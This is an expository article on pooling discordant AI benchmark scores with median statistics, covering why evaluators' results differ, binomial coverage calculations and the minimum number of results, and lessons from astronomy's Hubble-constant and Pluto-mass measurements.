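# Pooling conflicting evaluation results for one AI system with median statistics

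## What is being pooled, and what would an interval for it mean?

Median statistics is a method for combining several measurements of one quantity. It takes the median of the measurements as the estimate and derives a confidence interval from their ranking alone, ignoring the reported error bars. Gott, Vogeley and colleagues developed it for astronomy in *Median Statistics, H0, and the Accelerating Universe* (2001). Published values of the Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe, had often differed by several times their quoted uncertainty. AI evaluation has a problem that looks similar, because laboratories, government institutes and research groups test the same model on the same benchmark and publish different scores. One could treat those scores as repeated measurements of the model and pool them the same way, but whether the resulting interval would mean anything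 depends on what the scores measure.

### How a benchmark score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. An evaluator is a laboratory, company, institute or research team that runs a benchmark on a model and reports a score. To run GPQA-Diamond, the evaluator wraps each question in a prompt template, a short text that tells the model how to answer. It sends the prompt to the model, often through a company that hosts the model online, then finds the chosen letter in the reply and compares it with the answer key. The evaluator's result is the share of correct answers, so a model that gets 158 of the 198 questions right scores 79.8%.

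The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks and grades its answers. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond and found that each used a different prompt template. One template includes an instruction to think step by step, and another requires the last line of the response to be in a fixed format. The default temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, was 0 in one implementation, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth.

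The setup consists of the prompt, tools, sampling settings, access route, scoring rule and software. The access route is easy to overlook. In Epoch AI's tests, one hosting company did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

Some benchmarks give the model a long task, such as fixing a bug in a software project. Their setup also includes a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing "an agent" means testing the scaffold and the model together. According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, shifts the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

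### Why two results for one model differ

The most familiar reason is chance in the model's answers. A model may solve one task nine times in ten and another only half the time, so it may pass a task today and fail it tomorrow. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that some variation persists even at temperature zero because of factors on the host's side, such as how it batches requests.

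Scores can vary widely between runs of the same system. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of tool use, on the same 95 tasks in the same configuration, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that spread comes from the grading, because in the default scorer one language model writes new marking criteria for each task and a language model then applies them. Full reruns cannot show how much of the spread comes from chance in the agent's performance and how much from chance in the grading.

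The choice of tasks also affects the score, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a test with 100 true-or-false questions and a model that would get half of all such questions right. The model's score varies with the questions drawn, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Two evaluators who each drew their own 100 questions would therefore disagree by 5 points or more about half the time.

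Evaluators of a public benchmark, however, normally run the same published tasks, so the choice of tasks doesn't create differences between their scores. An unusually easy set raises everyone's score. Task choice affects the comparison again when an evaluator runs only part of the set, as OpenAI did when infrastructure problems limited it to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini.

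Scores can also differ because evaluators use different setups. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 63.7 and 48.8 reported for LLaMA 65B, an early open model, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The evaluators had used different harnesses. Running the model again would not close a gap like this, since each harness would keep producing its own score.

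Wang groups the effects of prompt formatting and answer extraction with chance variation in the answers, as additional "prediction noise". For pooling, it is safer to keep these effects separate from chance variation, because an evaluator usually fixes the formatting and extraction choices once, and their effect then does not average out over that evaluator's reruns.

### What a stated error bar leaves out

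Evaluators who report their uncertainty usually give a confidence interval, a range computed from the data by some rule. The rule's coverage is the probability that the range contains the number being estimated. If an evaluation were repeated many times using a rule with 95% coverage, about 95 in every 100 ranges would contain that number. The "95%" label is accurate only if the rule's assumptions hold.

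Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the calculation for benchmark scores. He treats the questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of similar questions. For a benchmark of *n* questions marked right or wrong, with a share *s* correct, the standard error is

√( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* ).

With 158 of 198 correct, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 74.2% to 85.4%. Miller splits the variance behind the formula into differences in difficulty between questions and variation in the model's answers to the same question. Neither part includes the evaluation setup. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and machine reasoning, likewise attributes the uncertainty of a single-run score to run-to-run variation and to having only 37 questions.

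The omission occurs because an evaluator estimates the error from the spread among its own answers, which all came from one setup. A prompt can lower the model's average score by four points and barely change that spread. To measure such effects, the evaluator would have to repeat the test with other prompts, harnesses and graders, which is expensive. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that, for a safety benchmark graded by language models, using three prompts and three judges cost nine times as much as using one of each and roughly halved the standard error.

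More data from the same setup does not help, and can make an interval's coverage worse. Messing used language models to judge matches between pairs of AI answers. The target was the average over three judges and five prompt wordings. Nominal 95% intervals built from one judge and one wording covered that target reasonably well at 100 matches, but their coverage fell to 78% at 2,000 matches. The extra matches had narrowed the intervals around the result for that one judge and wording, which differed from the target average.

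Some published error bars cover even less. According to Messing, SWE-bench reports scores without intervals, and the intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark, reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but none once Messing includes the choice of tasks and the variation between harnesses.

Two evaluators can therefore publish results whose error bars are far apart, even if neither has made a mistake. Results are discordant when they differ by more than their stated errors can explain. Discordance is the main reason to pool results with median statistics, which ignore the stated errors.

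### Which number the interval should contain

The target quantity is the number that an analyst wants the interval to contain. In astronomy the choice is fairly obvious, because the Hubble constant has a value whether or not anyone measures it, and every team is trying to estimate that value. An AI model has several possible target quantities, and readers cannot tell from a published percentage which one the evaluator meant to estimate.

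One ambiguity is which tasks the result is meant to cover. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The same percentage can estimate either, but the uncertainty differs because only generalized accuracy requires accounting for which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

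Suppose ten evaluators all run the same 198 questions. Their results can give some information about accuracy on that set, but not about how much easier or harder those questions are than the wider universe of questions, because all ten results share that difference. A pooled interval for generalized accuracy would therefore be too narrow, however many evaluators took part.

The setup is a second source of ambiguity. A model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond is a definite number only when the template, temperature and host are specified. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* because their system combines scores from many evaluators, using the median to filter out stray reports and then averaging the rest. They define the target as the mean score over a specified distribution of configurations, and argue that pooled results can't be interpreted without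 such a distribution. The counterpart for median statistics would be the median score over the setups that evaluators might use. That target is legitimate, but it depends on who the evaluators are. If half of them switched to a better scaffold, the target would change even though the model stayed the same.

An analyst might instead want the score under one reference setup, or the best score the model can reach. NAAIMES advises evaluators to hold prompts and settings constant when they are testing a specific prompt, and to look for the conditions under which the model performs best when they want to learn what it can do. Two competent evaluators who follow this advice for different purposes will get different numbers, and each may be right about the quantity they set out to measure.

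### The median and its two assumptions

Gott and colleagues credit the physicist Yakov Zeldovich with the intuition behind the method. At an astronomy meeting in Tallinn, he said that some watches in Russia were not very well made, so when three friends meet they compare the time. If their watches show 1:00, 1:05 and 5:00, he advised, they should take the median.

The median is the middle value of a sorted list, here 1:05. With an even number of values, it is usually the point halfway between the middle two. The average of the three watches is about 2:22, a time that none of them shows. If the third watch had shown 11:00, the average would have been two hours later, but the median would still have been 1:05.

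An order statistic is the value at a given rank in the sorted list. The smallest is X(1), the next is X(2), and so on; for the watches, X(1) is 1:00 and X(3) is 5:00. A median-statistics interval runs from one order statistic to another. *Use of the median in Physics and Astronomy* (2008) shows that, without knowing how the errors are distributed, one can calculate the probability that any such interval contains the true median. The calculation treats each result as a fair coin toss, equally likely to land above or below the true median, so the binomial distribution gives the confidence level.

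Gott and colleagues list four assumptions behind the usual chi-squared analysis, which weights each measurement by its stated error: the measurements are independent, there are no systematic effects, the errors are Gaussian, and the analyst knows their size. Of these, the coin-toss argument behind median statistics needs only the first two.

*Independence* means that knowing the error in one result doesn't help predict the error in another. If one evaluator's score is too high, another evaluator's score is no more likely to be too high.

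*No overall systematic error* means that the results do not tend to fall on one side of the target quantity. *Median statistics cosmological parameter values* (2013) states the condition as no systematic error "for the data set as a whole". A single result may be badly off, but as the number of results grows, half should fall above the true value and half below, so their median approaches it. *Median Confidence Regions in a Nonparametric Model* (2018) expresses the same idea as an equation in which each measurement is the true value plus an error whose median is zero. The errors need not be symmetric, so a few very large misses on one side do not violate the condition.

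The pool can also include both careful and sloppy evaluators, provided that each is as likely to overshoot the common median as to undershoot it. *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC* (2024) gives an interval whose coverage holds for any set of distributions with a common median. This generality makes the interval wider, because the method ignores the stated errors even when they are correct.

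Zeldovich's watches meet both assumptions if their faults are unrelated. They would not if the friends had all set them that morning by the same slow station clock. The median also wouldn't help much if one friend had just arrived from another time zone with a watch still set correctly to the time at home. Evaluations of AI models can have both problems. Evaluators run the same tasks, sometimes with the same harness or through the same host, and Yang and colleagues warn that reports can agree closely and still be biased. Evaluators also use different setups, so they may not be measuring the same number.

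Do evaluators' results for one AI model meet the two assumptions? If not, which number does a median-statistics interval contain, and how often?

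## How is the interval built, and how many results does it need?

Suppose that evaluators' results do meet both assumptions. An analyst can then work out the interval's coverage by counting coin tosses.

### From coin tosses to an interval

Call the true median θ, and let *n* be the number of results. Each result falls below θ with probability 1/2. (A result exactly equal to θ needs more care, which can wait until the discussion of ties.) Let *B* be the number of results below θ. Because the results are independent, *B* behaves like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin, so it follows the binomial distribution Binomial(*n*, 1/2):

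P(*B* = *b*) = C(*n*, *b*) / 2ⁿ,

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* results out of *n*.

We can't observe *B* without knowing θ, but each value of *B* puts θ in one place in the sorted list. For example, if three results fall below θ, then θ lies between X(3) and X(4). Gott and colleagues present the method this way, giving a probability for each gap between neighbouring results. With seven results, θ has a probability of 35/128, or 27.3%, of lying in each of the two gaps beside the middle result, and 1/128, or 0.8%, of lying beyond each end of the list.

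The usual interval runs from the *k*-th lowest result, X(*k*), to the *k*-th highest, X(*n*+1−*k*). The whole interval lies above θ if at most *k* − 1 results fall below θ, and it lies below θ if at most *k* − 1 results fall above. These two kinds of miss are equally likely and cannot happen together, so

coverage = 1 − 2 P(*B* ≤ *k* − 1).

*Statistical Inference for Probability Barycenters and Kolmogorov Moments* (2026) expresses the same quantity as the probability that *B* lies between *k* and *n* − *k*.

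Seven invented scores for one model are 61, 64, 66, 67, 68, 70 and 79, with a median of 67. The full range, 61 to 79, excludes θ only if all seven results fall on the same side of θ. That has probability 2/128, so the coverage is 98.4%. The next interval in, 64 to 70, also excludes θ if six results fall on one side and one on the other. P(*B* ≤ 1) is (1 + 7)/128, so the coverage is 1 − 2 × 8/128, or 87.5%. The narrowest interval, 66 to 68, has a coverage of 54.7%.

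If the highest score were 95 instead of 79, the interval would still run from 64 to 70, because that score would still rank highest and its size isn't used in the calculation. The mean would rise from 67.9 to 70.1, and the full range would widen from 61–79 to 61–95.

It is easy to include one term too many in the binomial sum. *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2026) uses the interval to summarise 15 repeated runs of several machine-learning methods. It gives X(5) to X(11) a confidence level of 92%, from a sum that includes the case *B* = 11. But if 11 results lie below the true median, X(11) is one of them, so the whole interval lies below the median. Without that case the coverage is 88.2%. A symmetric interval with at least 92% coverage would have to run from X(4) to X(12), which gives 96.5%. The same extra term appears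 in a remark in *Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC*, by the statisticians Manit Paul and Arun Kumar Kuchibhotla, although the formula in their appendix is correct.

### Why 95% takes six results

The widest interval between two results runs from the lowest to the highest. It misses θ only when every result falls on the same side of θ, which is as likely as *n* coin flips all landing the same way, a probability of 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. This is 6.25% with five results and 3.1% with six, so a 95% interval needs at least six results.

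| Number of results | Coverage of lowest to highest | Narrowest symmetric interval with at least 95% | Its coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | none | – |
| 3 | 75% | none | – |
| 4 | 87.5% | none | – |
| 5 | 93.75% | none | – |
| 6 | 96.9% | X(1) to X(6) | 96.9% |
| 7 | 98.4% | X(1) to X(7) | 98.4% |
| 8 | 99.2% | X(1) to X(8) | 99.2% |
| 9 | 99.6% | X(2) to X(8) | 96.1% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | X(3) to X(10) | 96.1% |
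| 15 | over 99.9% | X(4) to X(12) | 96.5% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | X(6) to X(15) | 95.9% |

Six results are therefore the minimum, but with six, seven or eight the symmetric 95% interval is the full range, so a single stray evaluator sets one of its limits. This weakens the method's main attraction, which is its tolerance of stray results. The analyst can first drop one result from each end at nine results, and two from each end at twelve. In general, when the interval starts at X(*k*), each end can have up to *k* − 1 stray results before one of them sets a limit.

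With eight results, the analyst can drop only the highest, because the interval need not be symmetric and X(1) to X(7) covers θ with probability 96.1%. However, they have to choose which end to drop before seeing the scores. An analyst who looks first and drops whichever result is further out can count on only 93.0%, the coverage of X(2) to X(7).

### Unequal evaluators and the smallest possible pool

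A theorem by Paul and Kuchibhotla justifies pooling results from careful and sloppy evaluators. If the results are independent and have the same median θ, the binomial interval contains θ with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the allowed probability of a miss (0.05 for a 95% interval). This holds for any α and any number of results.

Each result counts as one fair coin toss, whether its evaluator usually lands within half a point of θ or within ten points, so the number of results below θ is still binomial. *Use of the median in Physics and Astronomy* also proves that the median of an odd number of such results is as likely to lie above θ as below it. The theorem does not cover results with different medians.

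The second part of the theorem gives the number of results needed for limits that are actual scores:

*n* ≥ log₂(2/α).

The minimum for a 95% interval is 5.32, which rounds up to six results. A 90% interval needs five, and a 99% interval needs eight. With fewer results, the procedure returns the whole number line. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) builds this into its algorithm by setting X(0) to minus infinity and X(*n*+1) to plus infinity. The resulting 95% interval is correct but not useful, because it excludes no values.

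The same threshold applies to HulC, which builds an interval from a single dataset. The analyst splits the data into batches, computes an estimate from each and reports the range of the estimates. *Focused median bias reduction* (2026) gives the required number of batches as log₂(2/α), rounded up, when each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. A 95% interval (α = 0.05) therefore needs six batches. One evaluator could apply this to its own answers, but all six batches would come from one setup.

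No method can produce a bounded 95% interval from four or fewer results. This follows from a 1974 proof by the statistician Jan Lanke, which shows that no such interval exists at level 1 − α when *n* is below log₂(1/α). The proof doesn't settle the case of five results. Lanke's theorem gave the limit as log₂(2/α), which is one result higher and would also rule out five, but Paul and Kuchibhotla point out that the theorem is false as stated.

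Paul and Kuchibhotla describe a bounded interval for five results, though it is a strange one. The analyst picks an arbitrary number in advance, say 50, and stretches the range of the results, if necessary, to include it. If the five scores are 61, 64, 66, 67 and 68, the interval is 50 to 68. When θ is above 50, the interval misses θ only if all five results fall below it, which has probability 1/32, so the coverage is 96.9%. The lower limit carries no information, since the analyst made it up. With 0 in place of 50, the interval is just an upper bound of 68 on θ. So five results are enough for a 95% bound on one side, provided the analyst chose the side beforehand.

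An ordinary interval moves with the data, so if every score were three points higher, both limits would be too. Paul and Kuchibhotla conjectured that no bounded interval with this property exists with fewer than log₂(2/α) results. Zinovev (2026) proved this in *Confidence regions for a mean from sign-flipped residuals*. The proof holds even when the errors must be symmetric around θ, so an analyst with five results cannot get a bounded 95% interval of this kind by assuming symmetry. Assuming normal errors would allow one, since the standard *t* interval for a mean needs only two results, but its coverage then depends on the errors being normal.

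All these impossibility results concern a quantity that could lie anywhere on the number line. A benchmark score must lie between 0 and 100%, so someone with three results can always report that full range, which has perfect coverage but is too wide to be useful.

### Ties, rounding and interpolated limits

Benchmark scores change in steps of about half a percentage point on a 198-question test and 2.7 points on a 37-question test, so evaluators will sometimes report exactly the same score. A result may also equal θ exactly, so its chance of falling strictly below θ can be less than 1/2.

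With ties, an interval that includes its end points may have higher coverage than stated, but never lower. Paul and Kuchibhotla define a median as a value with at least half the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. The proof counts the results at or below θ and, separately, those at or above θ. Each count is at least as likely to reach *k* as the number of heads in *n* fair tosses, so the interval keeps at least the stated coverage.

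Ties can still make the interval uninformative. Gott and colleagues give the extreme case of a hundred coin flips, recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If 49 come up heads, the median is 0, but the 95% limits are 0 and 1, the only possible values.

Rounding can have the opposite effect and make the interval look more precise than it is. Suppose seven evaluators publish whole percentages of 66, then 67 five times, then 68. The interval from X(2) to X(6) runs from 67 to 67. This zero-width interval does have coverage of at least 87.5%, but for the median of the *rounded* scores. The median before rounding could be anywhere from 66.5 to 67.5. To cover the unrounded median, the analyst should extend each limit outward by half a rounding step.

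The coverage also changes in steps. With seven scores, a symmetric interval can have 87.5% or 98.4% coverage, but nothing in between. One could aim for 95% by placing each limit between two scores. Since 95% lies 31% of the way from 98.4% down to 87.5%, each limit would move 31% of the way toward the next score in, changing the interval from 61–79 to 61.9–76.2.

Interpolated limits no longer have an exact guarantee, because they depend on the distances between results, which the binomial argument does not cover. Suppose about half the evaluators lose a point or more to faults in their harness, while the rest land within a tenth of a point above θ. Whenever only one result lies above θ, the next result down pulls the interpolated upper limit below θ. The interval then misses at that end as often as one that stopped at X(6), and its coverage is about 93%, not 95%. Interpolation also weakens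 the protection against stray scores. If the 79 became 95, the upper limit would rise from 76.2 to 87.1.

Paul and Kuchibhotla review work by Olivier Guilbaud, who calculated the lowest coverage that interpolated limits of this kind can have, both in general and for symmetric distributions. They also use a method that achieves exactly 95% long-run coverage by choosing at random between two neighbouring intervals. For the seven scores, the analyst would report 61 to 79 with probability 0.69 and 64 to 70 with probability 0.31. Two analysts with identical scores could therefore publish different intervals, and I doubt many readers of an evaluation would accept that.

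The simplest approach is to report whatever confidence level the ranks give, without interpolating. Gott and colleagues do this, and report 97.8% for one set of 13 measurements.

### Changing the scale

An evaluator can express the same performance as an accuracy, an error rate or log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. An accuracy of 67% is an error rate of 33% and a log-odds of 0.71. A pooled result should not depend on which of these the analyst uses.

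The median passes this test. *Use of the median in Physics and Astronomy* shows that if you apply any continuous, strictly increasing or strictly decreasing function to a quantity, the new median is that function of the old median. Such a function keeps the results in order or exactly reverses them, so the middle one stays in the middle. The ends of the interval transform in the same way. For the seven scores, 64 to 70% accuracy becomes 30 to 36% error, with the ends swapped, or 0.58 to 0.85 in log-odds, and the coverage stays at 87.5%.

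Averaging on two different scales gives equivalent results only when the conversion between them is linear, as it is from accuracy to error rate but not from accuracy to log-odds. In the version of the seven scores where the highest is 95, the mean accuracy is 70.1%, but averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 72.9%. Both calculations are correct, and the scores don't determine which scale to average on. Most of the gap comes from the score of 95, because log-odds stretch distances near 100%.

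If one evaluator reports a perfect score, the log-odds of that score are infinite, and so is the mean. The median-statistics interval stays finite unless the infinite result is one of its limits. Behzadimanesh and colleagues chose the interval for a similar reason. They measured how complex a model had to be to reach a given accuracy, and recorded infinity for runs that never reached it.

When the number of results is even, the estimate is usually the average of the middle two, so it depends slightly on the scale. This does not affect the interval's limits, which are single results unless the analyst interpolates.

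### What the guarantee costs

If the errors are normal, using only the ranking of the results wastes information. Paul and Kuchibhotla report that, with many results, the median's interval is √(π/2) times as wide as the standard interval for the mean, or about 25% wider. Width shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of results, so matching the mean's interval takes π/2 times as many results, or about 57% more evaluators.

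Gott and colleagues compare the intervals for the mean and the median using a million imaginary penguins, whose weights follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 pounds and a standard deviation of 10. The 95% interval runs from 99.98 to 100.02 pounds for the mean and from 99.975 to 100.025 for the median. They then suppose that one penguin in a million weighs 100 million pounds and that the sample missed it. The true mean is then 200 pounds, far outside its interval, while the true median moves by only 0.000025 pounds and stays inside its own.

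The loss of precision is similar in small pools. For six results with normal errors, the full range averages 2.5 standard deviations wide, against 2.0 for the 95% *t* interval. Part of the difference is due to the range's higher coverage, 96.9% instead of 95%.

For other error shapes, the median's interval can be shorter than the mean's. Paul and Kuchibhotla cite a 1973 comparison of several intervals by Gottfried Noether. The interval for the mean was the shortest for normal errors, but the order-statistic interval was the shortest for double-exponential errors, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails. With many results that have double-exponential errors, the median's interval is about 71% as wide as the mean's. The Cauchy distribution is more extreme, producing outlying values so often that its variance is infinite. Gott and colleagues drew 101 values from a Cauchy distribution centred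 on 5. The standard formula for the mean gave a 95% interval from −0.32 to 19.48, and median statistics gave 4.41 to 5.11.

It would be hard to get a narrower interval by choosing a better method. As Paul and Kuchibhotla note, *Median Confidence Regions in a Nonparametric Model* shows that, for symmetric errors, no interval with the same distribution-free guarantee is narrower on average. To narrow the interval, the analyst has to assume something about the errors, and published evaluation results give little basis for choosing an assumption.

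### Where the next evaluator's result will fall

The interval of 64 to 70 is for θ. The next evaluator's score may fall outside it, because new results will scatter around θ as widely as the old ones did.

Gott and colleagues give a separate formula for the next result. If the new evaluator is like the others, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. It therefore has probability 1/(*n* + 1) of landing in each gap between neighbouring results, and the same probability of landing beyond each end. There are *n* − 1 gaps inside the observed range, so the next result falls inside that range with probability

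(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

The next score after these seven therefore has a 75% probability of falling between 61 and 79, although the same range covers θ with probability 98.4%. It has a 50% probability of falling between 64 and 70. The full range needs 39 results to have a 95% probability of containing the next one, while six are enough for it to cover θ with at least that probability.

The gap between the two probabilities grows as results accumulate. With 100 results, the interval from X(40) to X(61) covers θ with probability 96.5%, but the next result has only a 21 in 101 chance of falling inside it. This is because adding evaluators makes the estimate of the centre more precise without making the next evaluator more likely to agree with it.

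The same binomial argument also works for other quantiles, which helps an analyst interested in the spread. Lehmann and Paromau (2025), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, apply it to repeated training runs of machine-learning models. In one example, they compare runs that differ in the search for training settings with runs that differ in the random alteration of the training images. The mean accuracies are almost the same, 0.874 and 0.872, but the intervals for the 10% quantile, the accuracy that only one run in ten falls below, don't overlap. They are 0.870 to 0.873 for the first group and 0.860 to 0.868 for the second. Lehmann and Paromau conclude that 10 to 25 runs are enough for useful intervals, but quantiles far from the median need more results. A two-sided 95% interval needs at least 29 results for the 10% quantile, compared with six for the median.

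The formula for the next result also rests on different assumptions from the interval for θ. It needs more than equal medians, because a new evaluator who is much sloppier than the rest is more likely to produce a score outside the others' range. But it does not need the errors to balance around the target quantity. If every evaluator's score, including the next one, is three points too high, the formula still gives the right probability, while the interval for θ is centred three points above the number the analyst wanted.

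## How did the method fare on conflicting measurements in physics?

Physicists have applied median statistics to real measurements since 2001, and we can now check their results against better measurements. The main case is the Hubble constant, given below in kilometres per second of recession speed per megaparsec of distance (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years).

### Two camps and 331 values

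For decades, two groups of respected astronomers disagreed about the Hubble constant. Allan Sandage, Gustav Tammann and their collaborators typically published values near 50, with an error of 5, while Gérard de Vaucouleurs and his collaborators typically published values near 90, with an error of 10. Gott and colleagues worked out what to believe if these were the only two results. By the coin-toss argument, the probability is 25% that the constant is below 50, 50% that it is between 50 and 90, and 25% that it is above 90.

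The error-weighted average would be 58, with a 95% interval from 49 to 67. That interval is much narrower because its calculation assumes both error bars are correct, even though results so far apart suggest that at least one is too small. Today's leading estimates run from about 67 to 74, between the two camps and above the weighted interval, though some are only just above it.

Gott and colleagues then analysed a catalogue of nearly every published value, compiled by the astronomer John Huchra. The June 1999 version had 331 values, ranging from 24 to about 500. Their median was 67, with 95% limits of 65 and 69 from the binomial calculation. The mean was 80, with limits of 76 and 84, so the two intervals did not overlap.

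A few old values caused the difference. Edwin Hubble's early estimates reached about 500, partly because he had mistaken glowing clouds of gas for bright stars, an error that Sandage discussed in 1958. When Gott and colleagues removed the ten values published before Sandage's paper, the mean fell from 80 to 68, while the median stayed at 67. An analyst who knew about Hubble's mistake could have deleted those values and used the mean, but the median gave almost the same answer without that knowledge.

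The catalogue also shows how much the mean depends on the choice of scale. Astronomers could just as well have measured the Hubble time, which is 1 divided by the Hubble constant. Averaging the 331 Hubble times and converting back gives a Hubble constant of 66 instead of 80, but the median is 67 either way.

### From an error of 2 to an error of 5

A 95% error of only 2 was hard to believe, since astronomers had long argued over differences of 10 or more. The binomial calculation assumed that the 331 values were independent, but Gott and colleagues acknowledged that they were not.

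Most methods relied on Cepheids, pulsating stars whose true brightness can be worked out from their period, or on the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small nearby galaxy that astronomers use to calibrate other distances. If the Cloud is farther away than an astronomer assumes, every distance based on it is too short and every resulting Hubble constant is too high. Gott and colleagues could be sure that about 52 of the 331 values avoided this calibration, but the other 279, or 84%, could share one error.

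To estimate the size of the calibration error, they applied median statistics to the calibration itself. They grouped 38 published distances to the Cloud by method, found the median for each of the 11 methods, and then took the median of those medians. The 95% limits on this final median allowed the Hubble constant to be 8.0% lower or 9.6% higher. Since the error would affect 84% of the values, they multiplied both percentages by 0.84 and got roughly 7.5% in either direction, or 5 units. This is only an approximation, because a median does not shift in proportion to the share of values that shift.

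Gott and colleagues also grouped the Hubble values themselves, using the 18 types into which Huchra had sorted them, mostly by method. The medians of the types ranged from 30 to 87, and the median of those 18 medians was 70, with 95% limits of 64.5 and 74.5. Each type counts as one coin toss, whether it has 55 published values or three. (Counting ranks strictly, as in the previous section, gives limits of 64.5 and 76.5, with 96.9% coverage.) The two approaches suggested similar errors, and they adopted the slightly larger one. Their final result was 67, with a statistical error of 2 and a systematic error of 5, both at the 95% level.

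Finally, they checked whether any one team or period was driving the result.

| Values included | Median | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| All 331 | 67 | 65–69 |
| Without the Hubble Space Telescope Key Project | 65 | 62–68 |
| Without Sandage, Tammann and collaborators | 68 | 65–70 |
| Without de Vaucouleurs, van den Bergh and collaborators | 66 | 64–69 |
| Published from 1990 | 65 | 62–68 |
| Published after 1996 | 65 | 62–67 |
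| Medians of the 18 types | 70 | 64.5–74.5 |

The teams' own medians were far apart: 55 for Sandage and Tammann's group, 73 for the Key Project and 95 for de Vaucouleurs and van den Bergh's group. Removing any one team still changed the overall median by at most 2, so no single team controlled the result. But this test cannot detect an error in the shared calibration, because most of the remaining values depend on it too.

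Grouping the results by method moved the central estimate from 67 to 70, outside the original 95% limits, without adding any data. Much of the original precision had come from counting each paper as a new measurement. Huchra's catalogue included conference papers and summary articles that restated earlier results, and Sandage and Tammann's group had 51 entries, compared with 21 for de Vaucouleurs and van den Bergh's group.

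Grouping did not make the results fully independent either. One of the 18 types was a conference in Irvine, and another, with 70 values, was "Global Summary". Removing the Irvine group and two other doubtful types did not change the median of medians, but many of the remaining methods still relied on the same Cepheid distances.

### When most of the values are wrong

Gott and colleagues included a case in which the method failed. Astronomers first estimated Pluto's mass from small irregularities in Neptune's orbit. They mistook errors in the orbit for Pluto's pull, and many concluded that Pluto was heavier than the Earth. After the discovery of Pluto's moon Charon, they could accurately measure the combined mass of the pair, which is about 0.0025 Earth masses.

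The median of 60 published values for Pluto's mass was about 0.7 Earth masses, with 95% limits of 0.1 and 1.0. Even the lower limit is about 40 times too high. Hubble's mistake affected only a few of the 331 values for the Hubble constant, so it barely moved the median, but the Neptune error affected more than half of the Pluto values. A median can withstand errors of any size in a minority of the results, but not an error that most of them share.

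The 28 values published after 1950 have a median of 0.00246, almost exactly the accepted mass. Their mean is still far too high, at 0.157. The 95% limits run from 0.00236 to 0.08, so the upper limit is more than 30 times the accepted mass. Judging by the upper limit's rank, about a third of these later values were at least that high.

Gott and colleagues point out that such a large change over time would have been a strong clue to a systematic error, even for someone who knew nothing about Neptune's orbit. Dropping the older values cut Pluto's median by a factor of almost 300, but moved the Hubble median only from 67 to 65. Gott and colleagues conclude that "there is no magic bullet for faulty data sets". Checking for such a change is useful, but it works only once someone has found a better method, and it can't rule out a shared error that has stayed the same throughout.

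A shared error can matter even when it is smaller than the one in the Pluto example. The same paper applied median statistics to 42 distant supernovae (exploding stars), which astronomers had used to argue that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. It counted how many were brighter or fainter than each model predicted. For an empty universe with no cosmological constant (the term that drives the acceleration), 32 were fainter than predicted and 10 were brighter. For the best-fitting flat universe with a cosmological constant, the split was 21 to 21, which made that model 366 times as likely as the empty one.

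Acceleration is now part of standard cosmology, so the count favored the correct conclusion. Yet Gott and colleagues warned that a systematic shift of 0.14 magnitudes, about 14% in brightness, would reverse the odds. They had no evidence of such a shift. They advised treating a very strong result from median statistics as a reason to re-examine the assumptions of independence and no systematic error.

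### More values, and Newton's constant

Later researchers used median statistics to estimate the density of matter in the universe and other cosmological quantities. Bethapudi and Desai (2017), in *Median statistics estimates of Hubble and Newton's Constant*, returned to the Hubble constant with 576 values published up to September 2016. They grouped the values into 17 types by method and got a median of medians of 72.5, with 95% limits of 64.5 and 75.0. The median of medians fell to 68, with limits of 52.5 and 72.5, when they grouped the values by research team and similar factors instead. This difference of 4.5 is more than the full width of the 2001 statistical interval.

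The second interval is also too short. It comes from seven group medians, and as the previous section showed, an interval based on seven results must span their full range to reach 95% coverage. The published interval stops at the second-highest group median, so its coverage is only 93.0%. Its upper limit should be the highest group median, which is 95.

Bethapudi and Desai report 69.75 ± 5.25 for all 576 values without grouping. Those figures can't be right, since 331 values had already given an error of only 2. They match the median and limits of the 24 group medians in the paper's two tables. The median of the full set must be close to 69, because in their tables it stays between 68 and 69 whichever method is left out.

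The paper's limits for large sets have the opposite problem and are much too narrow. In a test on simulated data with known medians, all nine intervals that the paper labels 95% miss the true median. The simulated data meet the method's assumptions, so the fault must lie in the calculation. The limits from the 17 methods do agree with a direct count of ranks.

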